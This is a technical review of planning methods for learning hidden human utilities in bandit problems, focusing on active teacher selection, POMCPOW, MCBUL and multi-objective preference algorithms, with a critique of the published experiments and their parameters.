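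POMCPOW extends POMCP, the solver that Silver and Veness published in 2010. POMCP grows a similar tree, but each observation's branch contains only states that produced exactly that observation in a simulation, all with equal weight. POMCP can handle a version of PacMan with about 10^56 states.

The solver works poorly when observations are continuous, like sensor readings. Two simulations almost never produce exactly the same reading, so each branch contains only one state. The solver then plans as if a single turn would reveal the whole state, so it places no value on gathering information.

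To avoid this, POMCPOW limits the number of observation branches after an action to about kN^α, where N is the number of times it has tried the action and k and α are constants. It also weights the states in each branch by how consistent they are with the observation, so a branch can contain many states.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer tested this on a task in which an agent must reach a target but can locate itself accurately only after moving to a well-lit area. POMCPOW averaged a reward of 56.1, while a version of POMCP with limited branching but no weights averaged −7.3. When they rounded the observations to a finite set, ordinary POMCP did slightly better than POMCPOW, averaging 61.1.

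The published HUBs have finitely many possible observations. A pull in the paper example has at most three possible results and a query has six. Sunberg and Kochenderfer set k between 4 and 6 for POMCPOW, and with those values the limit would never affect a pull. POMCP might therefore work just as well for these problems.

POMCPOW's published procedure can count evidence twice when observations repeat. States that make apples likely reach the "apple" branch more often, and the procedure then gives them more weight for the same reason. In the fruit example, a simulated apple would raise the probability of the 75% share to 90%, when the correct probability is 75%. Double counting would also make simulated answers look more informative than they are. A program can avoid this by choosing the branch independently of the drawn state before assigning the weight, as the procedure already does once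 it reaches the branching limit. Freedman and colleagues don't discuss the issue.

### Three kinds of rollout

Freedman and colleagues compare three rules for the rollouts in step 5. The first picks a random arm or teacher, the second picks a random arm, and the third always pulls the arm with the highest expected utility under the current belief. Suppose the drawn state has the true relevance scores and conference mixes, the agent correctly believes that ICLR is best, and γ = 0.99.

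| Rollout rule | Average reward per turn | Estimated value of all later turns |
|---|---|---|
| Random action | 2.57 | 257 |
| Random arm | 5.13 | 513 |
| Best arm | 6.6 | 660 |

The best-arm rule gave the highest earnings in the paper's tests. The paper explains that this rule gives the most accurate estimates because it is closest to what the agent would actually do. An agent that has learned which conference is best won't keep choosing at random.

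Random rollouts also give information no value. A professor's simulated answer doesn't change which arms a random rule pulls, so asking looks like a wasted turn unless the search tree extends far enough to use the answer. Best-arm rollouts can use the answer to switch to a better arm. They also take little compute. The same arm in the same state has the same expected reward every turn, so the program can multiply that reward by 1/(1 − γ) instead of simulating hundreds of turns.

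These advantages depend on whether the "current belief" used in the rollout includes the simulated answers. Freedman and colleagues appear to mean that it does, but they don't say so explicitly. If it does, the first comparison between asking and pulling is the same as the one-question rule for the value of information, apart from anything the pull reveals about the arm. If the rollout used only the agent's real belief at the start of the search, it would ignore every simulated answer.

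Rollouts that ignored the answer would make asking look much less valuable. Suppose the agent knows what each fruit machine dispenses but not which fruit is better, and the taste-tester never makes mistakes. Asking loses 5 and then gains 3 on each later turn. The tree would have to extend two turns beyond the question before asking looked better than never asking. In the paper example, one perfect answer about whether Application papers are worth 8 or 6 gains 0.1 a day and uses a turn worth 5.8. The tree would have to extend 88 turns beyond the question for asking to look better.

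### Whether rollouts that never ask undervalue questions

Even when a best-arm rollout uses the simulated answers, it asks no further questions. The search can therefore account for the benefit of a series of questions only if the whole series fits in the tree. At γ = 0.999, the paper recommender gains from asking a professor with β = 1 for five answers about Application and Benchmark papers, but not from asking for only one. Because the query profile picks pairs at random, getting five answers about that pair takes fifteen queries on average. The search is unlikely to explore many sequences that long, so it may never find that asking is worthwhile.

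Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, found a severe version of this problem. Their agent, like the one Krueger and colleagues studied, sees a reward only if it makes a query, which carries a penalty. They started with an existing planner, BAMCP, whose rollouts never included queries. In theory BAMCP converges to the best policy as the number of simulations grows, but in practice it "queries far too little".

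They explain this as a vicious circle. The rollout rule learns only from rewards the agent has observed outside its simulations. The agent accepts the penalty for observing a reward only if its simulations show a benefit, and they show little benefit because the rollouts don't use what the simulated agent has learned.

In the improved version, BAMCP++, the rollout rule also learns from rewards observed during the simulation, so a simulated query can improve later choices. BAMCP++ also runs several rollouts from each new point in the tree before comparing the actions there, because a few unlucky results could otherwise make the solver stop querying too soon. It performed close to optimally on small bandit problems.

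If ATS updates its belief after each simulated answer, it already has the first of these improvements. It also kept asking questions throughout the published simulations, so it didn't fail the way BAMCP did. But this doesn't show that it asked often enough, because Freedman and colleagues couldn't compare it with the optimal policy.

### Choosing the teacher or only the time

ATS has two versions. In *specific selection*, asking each teacher is a separate action, so the agent decides both when to ask and which teacher to ask. In *general selection*, a single action sends the question to a randomly chosen teacher. Freedman and colleagues use general selection to represent ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback.

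General selection gives the paper recommender four actions instead of six. Both versions have the same utilities and arm distributions, so the state space stays the same size, although Freedman and colleagues write that general selection reduces it.

The smaller search gives the agent worse information. For a utility gap of 3, a randomly chosen professor is right 67% of the time, because only Professor 3 does much better than chance. The published definition of an observation includes the pair and the answer but not the teacher's identity. An agent that didn't know who had answered would need about 21 answers to be 95% sure of the order of two paper types by majority vote. With specific selection, one answer from Professor 3 is enough. In the published tests, specific selection earned much more.

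### What the theory guarantees

Freedman and colleagues say that ATS converges to the best action for its current belief as the number of simulations per turn increases. They attribute this guarantee to POMCPOW, but the works they cite don't prove it for that solver.

Silver and Veness prove that POMCP's tree search converges when the agent's belief is correct and the agent plans over a limited number of turns. The bias in the estimated value of a point in the tree shrinks in proportion to (ln N)/N, where N is the number of simulations that reach that point. Sunberg and Kochenderfer write that POMCPOW's theoretical properties "remain to be proven". Lim, Tomlin and Sunberg (2019), in *Sparse Tree Search Optimality Guarantees in POMDPs with Continuous Observation Spaces*, confirm that POMCPOW had no guarantee of finding the best solution even with unlimited computation. They prove convergence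 for a simpler algorithm that also uses weighted particles, but that algorithm explores every branch and is practical only for toy problems.

The claim would be better supported if ATS used POMCP. A HUB has finitely many actions and observations, so Silver and Veness's theorem would apply if the agent updated its belief exactly and planned only up to some distant turn, after which discounting makes the rewards negligible.

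Another option is Sparse-PFT, a solver by Lim, Becker and colleagues that runs a UCB search over beliefs approximated by C weighted particles. They prove that replacing each exact belief with these particles is unlikely to change the value of the best plan much when C is large enough. For a tree D turns deep, the probability of a larger error shrinks roughly like C^D exp(−tC), where t depends on the problem and the accuracy required. Sparse-PFT performed about as well as other leading solvers on five test problems.

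None of this shows how many simulations ATS needs. Freedman and colleagues give no finite-time bound, and explain that such a bound would have to account jointly for the cost of information and the value of future actions. The lack of a bound matters because BAMCP also converges in theory, but asked too few questions when its computing time was limited.

### Computing cost and larger problems

POMCPOW's time per decision grows in proportion to nd ln n, where n is the number of simulations and d is the search depth, so doubling the number of simulations slightly more than doubles the time. Sunberg and Kochenderfer allowed one second per decision in their tests, and Silver and Veness report that POMCP can run hundreds of thousands of simulations per second.

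The number of possible futures grows much faster. In the paper example, each turn has up to 27 possible combinations of action and observation, so there are up to 729 sequences of two turns. With 100 conferences, twenty types of paper and three professors, there would be about 9.9 million two-turn sequences. *Bayesian Optimized Monte Carlo Planning* states that large action and observation spaces lead to shallow search trees with poor value estimates. MCBUL, the algorithm of Reymond and colleagues, has the same difficulty because it also searches over sequences of pulls and queries.

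ATS also limits utilities to a list of discrete values. If the values are a distance h apart and the agent settles on those nearest the true utilities, each estimate is off by at most h/2, so rounding can make the agent choose an arm that is at most h worse than the best. A finer list reduces this loss, but an exact belief then has to cover more utility functions. Halving h multiplies their number by about eight for three outputs and by about a million for twenty.

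Freedman and colleagues suggest variational inference, which approximates a complicated belief with a simpler one, and state abstraction, which groups similar states together. They call it a significant engineering challenge to extend the algorithm to neural reward models, which would use Laplace approximations or ensembles in place of exact beliefs. They still expect the idea of planning around teachers' costs and reliability to carry over.

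An ensemble could work like a particle filter, with each network representing one possible utility function. A simulated answer would change the weight given to each network without retraining it, which would keep the search fast. But a small ensemble would soon run out of plausible candidates. If each answer ruled out half of the remaining networks, an ensemble of 100 would have only one or two left after six answers. Unless the agent then trained new networks, it would become far too confident in the few that remained.

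## Simulated tests of active teacher selection

Freedman and colleagues tested active teacher selection (ATS) on the paper-recommendation problem and on a simulated COVID-19 vaccine trial. In paper recommendation, ATS obtained more utility than any other algorithm they tried. In the vaccine trial, it found the best vaccine but obtained slightly less utility than a program that gave out vaccines at random.

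### The paper-recommendation tests

The tests used 20 versions of the problem, each with its own relevance scores and conference mixes. Every version had the same three professors, who had β values of 0, 0.01 and 50 and charged no fees. Each algorithm ran 25 times on every version, for 1,000 turns per run.

| Algorithm | What it does |
|---|---|
| ATS, specific selection | Plans every turn, choosing a conference or a particular professor |
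| ATS, general selection | Plans every turn, but a question goes to a random professor |
| Naive[50], Naive[100], Naive[200] | Mixes random recommendations and questions for 50, 100 or 200 turns, then always recommends the conference that looks best |
| Random | Picks any of the six actions at random |
| Random Arms | Picks a conference at random and never asks |

ATS with specific selection had the highest discounted reward and estimated the relevance scores most accurately. It asked fewer questions than the naive learners at the start but kept asking occasionally until the end of the run.

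ATS was no better than Naive[100] and Naive[200] at finding the best conference. Freedman and colleagues report that ATS and the naive learners recommended it about three times as often as Random and about twice as often as Random Arms. Random recommends it on one turn in six and Random Arms on one in three, so these ratios imply a rate between 50% and 67%. A naive learner never changes its recommendation after it commits, so roughly a third to a half of the naive runs must have settled permanently on a worse conference.

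Another possible reason ATS missed the best conference is that it plans again on every turn, so one poor choice barely changes the total. In the original example, where ICLR is worth 6.6 a day and ICML 5.6, recommending ICML once and ICLR ever after loses 1.0 out of 660 at γ = 0.99. If the simulated totals vary by about 100 from one drawn state to the next, an average over 1,000 simulations is still off by about 3, and the planner would often rank ICML above ICLR. Freedman and colleagues don't report how many simulations they ran for each decision.

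The same kind of error could explain why ATS kept asking questions. A late question probably had almost no value, although Freedman and colleagues describe the late questions as a chance to improve its estimates. One answer from Professor 3 settles the order of a pair, and it would take thousands of answers from Professor 2 to reveal the size of a gap. A late question also gave up only 1% of the simulated total, and a noisy planner could easily overlook a loss that small.

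### A nearly random teacher for the naive learners

The naive learners relied on Professor 2, whose β is 0.01. Freedman and colleagues explain that they picked the intermediate of the three teachers.

In 200 exploratory turns a naive learner asks about 100 questions. The printed algorithm spreads them over all three professors, which leaves about 11 usable answers for each pair of paper types. The description of the tests has Professor 2 answering every question, which gives about 33. Neither number is nearly enough. If 7 of 11 answers favour one type, the formula gives a utility gap of

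ln(7/4) / 0.01 ≈ 56,

when the relevance scores in the example run only from 1 to 8. Eleven answers can't split evenly, so the smallest gap the formula could return is 18. With 33 answers the smallest is 6, and the typical error is about 35.

Even the order of the types stays uncertain. Application and Theory papers have the widest gap in the example, but taking the majority of 33 answers would order them correctly only about 58% of the time. A rough calculation suggests that Naive[200] would choose ICLR in about 40% of runs, compared with 33% for a random guess.

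That is lower than the 50–67% implied by the published ratios. Some of the other 19 versions may have been easier, or the program may have differed from its description. Readers can't check this using the published code link, because its address in the journal version still contains the word "redacted".

The accuracy results have a related problem. ATS considers only relevance scores on a fixed list, so its estimates always stay within the allowed range. Naive[200] has no such limit, and on average it would score the best type of paper about 46 above the worst. In the example, an agent that asked nothing and guessed 4.5 for every type would be off by at most 3.5. So ATS could have had much more accurate scores than the naive learners without asking better questions.

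Freedman and colleagues meant the naive learners to represent current RLHF practice, but Professor 2 is a poor stand-in for an ordinary annotator. Their paper cites RLHF projects in which annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. If two equally accurate raters make independent mistakes and disagree 30% of the time, each is right about 82% of the time. Professor 2 is right only 50.75% of the time at a gap of 3.

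A fairer baseline would have asked Professor 3. The naive algorithm's formula returns infinite gaps for such a reliable teacher, but a simple learner could use the ranking alone and assume that the middle type of paper is worth halfway between the other two. In the example, it would value Benchmark papers at 4.5 instead of 5, making ICML worth 5.2, and would correctly choose ICLR. With random pairs, it would need 5.5 questions on average to cover all three pairs. Freedman and colleagues didn't test such a learner or the two closest earlier methods, which are to ask the most rational teacher every time and to ask the teacher whose next answer should most reduce the error in the belief.

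### Schedules that explore for too long

The naive learners were also at a disadvantage because they explored during the early turns, which count most under discounting. At γ = 0.99, the first 50 turns carry 39% of the total weight and the first 200 carry 87%. The table gives each strategy's discounted utility in the original example. This assumes, in the naive learners' favour, that they all pick ICLR as soon as they stop exploring.

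| Strategy | Discounted earnings |
|---|---|
| ICLR from the first turn | 660 |
| Explore for 20 turns, then ICLR | 587 |
| Random Arms | 513 |
| Naive[50] | 501 |
| Naive[100] | 404 |
| Naive[200] | 311 |
| Random | 257 |

All three naive learners would earn less than a recommender that always picked conferences at random, even though they end up with the right answer. A better teacher could not have changed that. A 20-turn schedule would do much better if ten questions and ten recommendations were enough to identify ICLR, which they often might be with Professor 3.

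The test shows that ATS avoids the losses from a badly chosen schedule. Nobody has to tell it how long to explore or whom to ask, which is useful when the designer doesn't know. Freedman and colleagues write that the gap between ATS and the naive learners demonstrates the benefit of replacing a rigid schedule with adaptive timing, but ATS also had access to a far better teacher and used its evidence more efficiently, so the comparison can't separate the effect of timing from these advantages. To isolate timing, one could give a second agent the same beliefs and professors but make it ask all its questions at the start.

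### Specific and general selection

The comparison between the two versions of ATS is cleaner because both keep a belief over the same possible utilities. Specific selection earned more throughout the run and learned the relevance scores much more accurately. General selection recommended all three conferences about equally often and typically failed to find the best one.

This failure is surprising because, at a gap of 3, a randomly chosen professor is right 67% of the time, far more often than Professor 2. Yet the naive learners found the best conference more often than general selection did. One possible cause is the β that the agent assigned to the unnamed professor, which Freedman and colleagues don't report. If they used the average of the three, about 17, an agent that expected such a reliable teacher but saw it make mistakes a third of the time would infer a gap of only ln(2)/17 ≈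 0.04. It would treat the types of paper as almost equally relevant and have no reason to prefer any conference. The result would then reflect a wrong model of the teacher as well as the lack of choice.

Choosing between professors was also unusually valuable in this test because one is almost perfect and the other two are almost useless. An agent could get the whole benefit by asking Professor 3 every time. The result therefore doesn't show that ATS can recognise when a less reliable teacher would be more informative, which is one of the reasons Freedman and colleagues give for planning over teachers. They don't discuss how often ATS asked each professor.

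### Raising the fees

Freedman and colleagues also charged fees of 1, 2 and 3 for questions to the three professors, and multiplied all three fees by a common factor. As the fees rose, ATS asked fewer questions, took longer to find the best conference and earned slightly less.

This is the most direct evidence that ATS adjusts its timing sensibly, because only the fees changed. The small drop in earnings is plausible. If Professor 3 charges 3 per answer, the 5.5 questions needed on average to cover every pair cost 16.5 in fees, or 2.5% of the 660 available in the example. The test doesn't show whether ATS asked the right number of questions at each fee, since nobody has computed the optimal policy for comparison.

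### The vaccine trial

In the vaccine problem, the three COVID-19 tests act as teachers, and the arms are two vaccines and no vaccine.

| Outcome | Utility | Vaccine A | Vaccine B | No vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No symptoms | 8 | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| Cough | 3 | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Fever | 0.5 | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| **Expected utility** | | **7.5** | **5.75** | **5.0** |

Freedman and colleagues took the prices and accuracies of the tests from real data, but made up the utilities and the effects of the vaccines. They call the study a proof of concept. They ran each algorithm 25 times, for 1,000 turns per run, on this single problem. It has five times as many possible states as the paper problem because the agent considers more finely spaced values.

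ATS gave Vaccine A more often as the trial went on. The naive learners also found Vaccine A, but ran more tests than they needed. Random Arms, the program that earned slightly more than ATS, never tested anyone and so never found the best vaccine.

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ATS was the only algorithm to achieve both goals of the trial, finding the best vaccine and limiting infections. But in their earlier preprint, from 2023, they listed Naive[50] alongside ATS and Random Arms among the algorithms that performed well, and added that the naive algorithms also identified the best vaccine. By that account, Naive[50] achieved both goals too.

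It is unclear how the naive learners managed this. If they again used the middle teacher, they relied on the antigen test. With its published β of 1.32, this test wrongly compares a patient without symptoms and one with a fever about once in 20,000 comparisons. Naive[50] would get only about eight results for that pair, all in agreement, and its formula would return an infinite gap. Every arm leaves some patients without symptoms, so every arm would look infinitely good. The program must have handled this, but the published description doesn't explain how. Vaccine A comes first in the list of arms, so taking the first of several tied options would have produced the right answer by accident.

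### Why random vaccination earned more

In the preprint, Freedman and colleagues attributed the success of random vaccination to the high cost of reliable testing. In a later workshop version, they explained it by pointing out that Random Arms vaccinates on every turn. They give both reasons in the journal version, where their summary of the results suggests that avoiding high testing costs was the likely cause.

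The printed fees are too small for that. The highest is 0.31, while pulling any arm on the turn used for a test would have earned at least 5.0. At γ = 0.99, an agent that ran an RT-PCR test on every turn forever would pay only 31 in fees, but it would forgo the 608 that Random Arms can expect to earn. Random Arms did well mainly because it never gave up a turn to testing.

A good learner should still have beaten Random Arms. Giving Vaccine A from the first turn would earn 750. An agent that spent its first 40 turns on 30 random vaccinations and ten RT-PCR tests, then gave everyone Vaccine A, would earn about 650 after test fees. Ten tests would usually be enough, because Vaccine A is the best arm whenever having no symptoms is the best outcome, and the agent doesn't need to know whether a cough is better than a fever. Since ATS earned slightly less than Random Arms, it probably spent too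 many early turns on tests or on worse arms.

### Checking the printed parameters

The fees and β values in the vaccine problem don't match the text. The fees correspond to a scaling factor of 0.005 instead of the stated 0.05, but even at 0.05 they would be smaller than the loss from giving up a turn.

The β values have a larger effect. Freedman and colleagues derived each β from the test's sensitivity (the share of infections it detects), apparently without dividing by 7.5, the utility gap between the best and worst outcomes. The table shows each test's accuracy under the printed β and under β divided by 7.5.

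| Test | β | Cough against fever | No symptoms against cough | No symptoms against fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, as printed | 0.36 | 71% | 86% | 94% |
| Survey, divided | 0.048 | 53% | 56% | 59% |
| Antigen, as printed | 1.32 | 96% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
| Antigen, divided | 0.176 | 61% | 71% | 79% |
| RT-PCR, as printed | 2.54 | 99.8% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| RT-PCR, divided | 0.339 | 70% | 84% | 93% |

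With the printed values, one RT-PCR result for each pair is almost enough to establish the order of the outcomes. With the divided values, an agent would need about five results to be 95% sure that having no symptoms is better than a cough, and about three to be 95% sure that it is better than a fever. Each extra test uses a turn, so ATS would probably have fallen further behind random vaccination.

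Sensitivity is also the wrong measure to start from, because it leaves out false alarms. A test that came back positive for everyone would have a sensitivity of 100% but couldn't rank any two patients. If each patient gets a positive or negative result and a coin toss settles ties, the chance of ranking an infected and a healthy patient correctly is the average of the test's sensitivity and specificity. Specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. With no false alarms, the chance of a correct ranking would be 79% for the survey, 89% for the antigen test and 96% for the RT-PCR test.

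## Methods for arms with several measured outcomes

Researchers studying multi-objective bandits worked on almost the same problem as the hidden-utility bandit (HUB) several years earlier, though Freedman and colleagues don't discuss this work. In a *multi-objective bandit*, pulling an arm returns a list of measurements instead of a single reward. An agent choosing between ways to deploy ambulances, for example, might record the response time, the fuel cost and the drivers' stress. It doesn't know how much the user cares about each of these, so it asks the user to compare two lists.

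### How close the two problems are

We can rewrite any HUB as a multi-objective bandit. Suppose the paper recommender records each paper as three numbers, with a 1 for the paper's own type and a 0 for the other two. ICLR's averages are then (0.8, 0, 0.2), which are its proportions of Application, Benchmark and Theory papers. Its expected utility is the sum of these averages weighted by the relevance scores 8, 5 and 1.

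The reverse doesn't hold, because measurements are usually continuous and a HUB has only finitely many outputs. Most multi-objective methods also assume a single user, so the agent doesn't have to choose which teacher to ask. The biggest difference is that asking a question usually doesn't use up a turn. The user answers while the agent keeps pulling arms, so the agent loses no utility by asking.

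Some of these methods ask the user about averages instead of single outputs. The paper recommender, for example, would ask whether the student prefers ICLR's mix of papers or ICML's. One reliable answer would determine which conference to recommend, whereas Professor 3's comparisons of single papers never could.

Averaging an arm's outputs before computing utility can also give a misleading value. Suppose utility is 6.25 times the product of two measurements, and an arm returns (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half. Every output has a utility of 0, so a HUB agent would value the arm at 0, but the average output, (0.5, 0.5), has a utility of 1.56. The two approaches agree when utility is a weighted sum of the measurements. Otherwise, the designer has to decide whether the user cares about long-run averages or each separate output.

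### Asking when two guesses disagree

Thompson sampling is a standard rule for ordinary bandits. The agent draws one plausible average reward for each arm from its belief and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Draws for an unfamiliar arm vary widely, so the agent still tries it sometimes.

Interactive Thompson sampling (ITS), from 2017, extends the rule to hidden utilities. It assumes that utility is a weighted sum of the measurements, with positive weights that add up to 1. On each turn the agent makes two guesses, each with its own arm averages and weights. If a different arm is best under each guess, the agent asks the user to compare those arms' averages. It then pulls the arm that is best under the first guess. Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits with Gaussian Process Utility Models*, report that ITS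 needs about as many pulls as ordinary Thompson sampling with visible rewards.

However, a weighted sum can't represent a user who wants a balance. Roijers and colleagues show this with five arms. Three have average measurements of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1), and the other two are clearly worse. Utility is again 6.25 times the product of the measurements, so the balanced arm is worth 1 and the two lopsided arms are worth 0.56 each. But under any weights, one of the lopsided arms scores at least 0.5, while the balanced arm scores exactly 0.4. An agent that only considers weighted sums will keep choosing a lopsided arm and lose 0.44 in utility on each pull. In their test, the regret of ITS kept growing in proportion to the number of pulls.

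Their own algorithm, Gaussian-process utility Thompson sampling (GUTS), drops the weighted sum. It represents its belief about utility as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. The process predicts the utility of any list of measurements and how uncertain that prediction is, and it treats similar lists as having similar utilities. Each turn works like this:

1. Draw one set of arm averages from the belief about the arms.
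2. Discard every arm that is *Pareto-dominated*, meaning that another arm is at least as good on every measurement and better on at least one.
3. Draw two utility functions from the Gaussian process and find the best remaining arm under each.
4. If the two arms differ, and a statistical test on the data so far also finds a significant difference between them, ask the user to compare their averages.
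5. Pull the arm that the first utility function favours, and record the measurements.

In the five-arm problem, (0.4, 0.4) might be the best arm under one utility function, which rewards balance, and (0.9, 0.1) the best under the other, which gives more weight to the first measurement. The agent would then ask the user to compare those two arms. It wouldn't ask about two arms that are not the best under either function, however uncertain it was about their order.

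GUTS draws only one set of averages because a second set leads to unnecessary questions. Two guesses with the same utility function can still give different best arms if their averages differ, and the agent would learn nothing about the averages from the user's answer. An earlier version of GUTS, in *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits for Any Utility Function* (Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2018), drew two sets. In the later paper's comparison, the two methods had about the same regret, but drawing a single set led to fewer questions.

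Step 2 uses the assumption that a higher value of any measurement is never worse, which can save a lot of questions. In the simulated COVID-19 vaccine trial, suppose the agent measured the share of patients without symptoms and the share without a fever. Vaccine A would score 90% and 100%, Vaccine B 60% and 90%, and no vaccine 50% and 80%. Once GUTS had estimated these shares, it would discard everything except Vaccine A without asking anyone. The HUB agent, by contrast, gives up turns to learn that having no symptoms is better than having a fever, because its model doesn't include that ranking.

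### How much regret and how many questions

Roijers and colleagues compared GUTS with a Thompson sampling agent that knew the true utility function. They used 30 random problems with 20 arms, two measurements and cubic utility functions. The simulated user's answers were slightly noisy. After 1,500 pulls, GUTS had 5.8% more regret than the agent that knew the utility.

That version could ask a question on every turn, which a real user might not tolerate. Another version therefore makes the agent wait for a number of pulls after each question. The table shows regret after 500 pulls.

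| Wait after each question | Extra regret compared with knowing the utility | Questions compared with no wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 pulls | 18.6% | 78.9% |
| 10 pulls | 25.3% | 64.1% |
| 20 pulls | 38.8% | 45.4% |

Waiting 20 pulls cuts the number of questions by more than half. Roijers and colleagues suggest that each question is then more informative because the agent has learned more about the arms. They don't report the extra regret after 500 pulls with no wait, so we can't tell how much of the 38.8% comes from waiting.

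GUTS was also effective on a problem based on organic farming, where the aim is to attract two species of pest-eating insect. Utility is the smaller of the two species' average counts. The gap between GUTS and the agent that knew the utility grew when there were four or six measurements instead of two, because the Gaussian process had to learn a more complicated function.

The algorithm handled noise of up to 10% of the best arm's utility. At 20%, regret rose suddenly in many runs after a series of wrong answers led the agent to a worse arm. All of these results come from simulations. Roijers and colleagues give no regret bound because they found the Gaussian process too hard to analyse.

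The disagreement rule suits problems where asking a question sacrifices little utility, because it ignores how much the answer would improve later choices. The paper recommender that can't tell whether Application papers are worth 8 or 6 would soon ask, because two random draws favour different conferences half the time. At γ = 0.9, however, a perfect answer would add only 0.9 to its later utility, while asking would use up a turn worth 5.8.

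### Timing a fixed number of questions

Reymond and colleagues set separate budgets for pulls and queries, so the agent gains nothing by leaving a query unused. It has to decide when to ask, but not whether asking is worthwhile.

Their algorithm, Monte-Carlo Bayesian Utility Learning (MCBUL), again uses weighted sums. For two measurements, it uses 100 evenly spaced pairs of weights, called particles, and initially gives them equal probability. After each answer from the user, it multiplies the probability of every particle consistent with that answer by 0.95 and the probability of every other particle by 0.05, then rescales the probabilities.

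Suppose the user prefers the list (0.6, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.6). This choice is right only if the weight on the first measurement is at least 0.6, so the answer raises the probability of such a weight from about 40% to 93%. If the user never made mistakes, the answer would prove that the weight is at least 0.6, and the next question could test whether it is above 0.8. Ten well-chosen questions could narrow the weight to about a thousandth of its original range.

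So a perfectly reliable user can reveal the size of a trade-off if the agent can vary what it asks about. Professor 3 can't reveal it to the paper recommender, because there are only three types of paper to compare.

MCBUL chooses its questions by drawing one particle and one possible output for each arm, then showing the user the two outputs with the highest utility. To decide whether to ask a question or pull an arm, it runs a tree search based on POMCP, the planner that POMCPOW extends. Each simulation draws a complete bandit, including the weights, from the agent's beliefs and plays it until both budgets are used up. Simulated outputs are almost never identical, so the search groups them into bins to reuse branches of the tree.

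Reymond and colleagues tried two ways of scoring a simulation. The first score is 1 if the agent ends up naming the best arm of the imaginary bandit and 0 otherwise. The second is the agent's final confidence in its favourite arm. If the agent's beliefs are sound, the two scores should have nearly the same average, because an agent that is 80% confident should be right 80% of the time. The second score varies less from one simulation to the next, and it gave similar results with about a tenth as many simulations. But each simulation takes longer, because the agent estimates its confidence from 1,000 random draws.

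The experiments compared MCBUL with simpler agents that asked the same number of questions at fixed times. These agents choose arms by top-two Thompson sampling, which splits pulls between the arm that looks best and its closest rival. The table shows how often each agent identified the best arm in two sets of random bandits.

| When the agent asks | 10,000 bandits | 30 bandits |
|---|---|---|
| After pulling every arm equally often | 67.0% | |
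| After all pulls | 67.8% | |
| Before any pulls | 72.7% | |
| At even intervals | 75.1% | 74.5% |
| When MCBUL decides | | 78.4% |
| Never, because it knows the utility | 83.3% | 85.3% |

Asking at the end works badly because the agent uses all its pulls before it knows which arms matter, so it has to learn about every arm that might suit some user. Asking at the start avoids this, but the agent then has to invent its questions without knowing what the arms can produce.

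With 100,000 simulations for each decision, MCBUL beat the agent that asked at even intervals on all 30 bandits and closed 36% of the gap between that agent and one that knew the utility. MCBUL's tree search also chooses which arm to pull, so not all of its improvement comes from better timing. The agents with fixed schedules, which asked first, last or at even intervals, all used the same beliefs and the same rule for pulling arms, so the differences between them come from timing.

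### MCBUL and active teacher selection

MCBUL is the method most similar to active teacher selection (ATS), since both plan when to ask questions by simulating possible futures. No published test of either method includes the other.

| | ATS | MCBUL |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | High discounted earnings | Naming the best arm at the end |
| Cost of a question | A turn and any fee | One question from a fixed budget |
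| Who answers | One of several teachers | One user |
| Expected mistakes | Fewer when the utility gap is wide | 5%, whatever the gap |
| Which pair | Random | Outputs of two arms that may be the best |
| Possible utilities | Any listed value for each output | Weighted sums of measurements |
| Belief about utility | Exact or nearly exact | 100 particles |
| Later turns in a simulation | Pulls only, in the best version | Pulls and any remaining questions |

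MCBUL's simulations have an advantage in the last row because they continue until the agent has used every remaining question. They therefore include the benefit of later answers, which ATS can miss.

However, MCBUL avoids the central difficulty in a HUB, which is comparing the value of a teacher's answer with the utility of pulling an arm. A less reliable teacher is also never useful in MCBUL, because MCBUL assumes the same error rate for every pair.

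MCBUL's search quickly gets harder as the number of measurements grows. With ten bins per measurement, outputs can fall into 100 bins for two measurements and a million for six. The number of particles needed to cover the possible weights also grows exponentially.

### Slow experiments and quick questions

Many engineering problems involve a continuous range of options instead of a fixed set of arms. For example, a company designing a car can vary the thickness of each part continuously, and each crash simulation takes a long time. *Bayesian optimisation* methods are designed for such problems, and use a probabilistic model of the results so far to choose the next design to test.

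*Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) adds a hidden utility. A design x produces a list of outcomes f(x), which a user values at g(f(x)). Both f and g are unknown, and the agent models each with a Gaussian process. A HUB agent likewise separates outcomes from utility.

The method alternates between two stages. In the preference stage, the user answers a series of questions, and the agent updates its model of g after each answer. In the experiment stage, the agent tests a batch of new designs. It picks the batch with the highest expected improvement over the best design so far, averaged over its uncertainty about both f and g. At the end, the user chooses from the tested designs.

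To choose a question, the agent looks for the pair of outcome lists y₁ and y₂ with the highest

EUBO(y₁, y₂) = E[ max{ g(y₁), g(y₂) } ],

which stands for the expected utility of the best option. Suppose one of two outcomes is worth 8 and the other 4, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Two other outcomes are worth 3 and 1, also in an unknown order. A reliable answer about either pair would resolve the same amount of uncertainty. But EUBO is 8 for the first pair and 3 for the second, so the agent asks about the first, where the answer could affect its final choice.

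Lin and colleagues prove that if the user makes no mistakes, a pair that maximises EUBO also maximises the value of information, V′ − V from the one-question rule. After hearing an answer, the agent can always choose the option the user preferred, so a question's value before subtracting V is at least its EUBO. For any question, the agent would choose some outcome after each of the two possible answers. A comparison between those two outcomes has an EUBO at least as high as the original question's value before subtracting V. The best question is therefore a choice between two outcomes the agent might finally pick.

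If the user's judgement of each option has random noise of size λ, asking about the pair with the highest EUBO gives a value at most 0.43λ below that of the best question without noise. The proof is slightly loose, and the bound can be tightened to 0.24λ. EUBO is also much faster to compute than the full value of information, which matters when a person is waiting for the next question.

The agent can show the user hypothetical outcomes. To choose them, it draws one plausible version of f from its model and looks for the best pair among the outcomes that this version could produce, which keeps the questions close to what is achievable. When Lin and colleagues allowed any combination of outcomes within broad limits, the agent asked too many questions about impossible outcomes and did worse.

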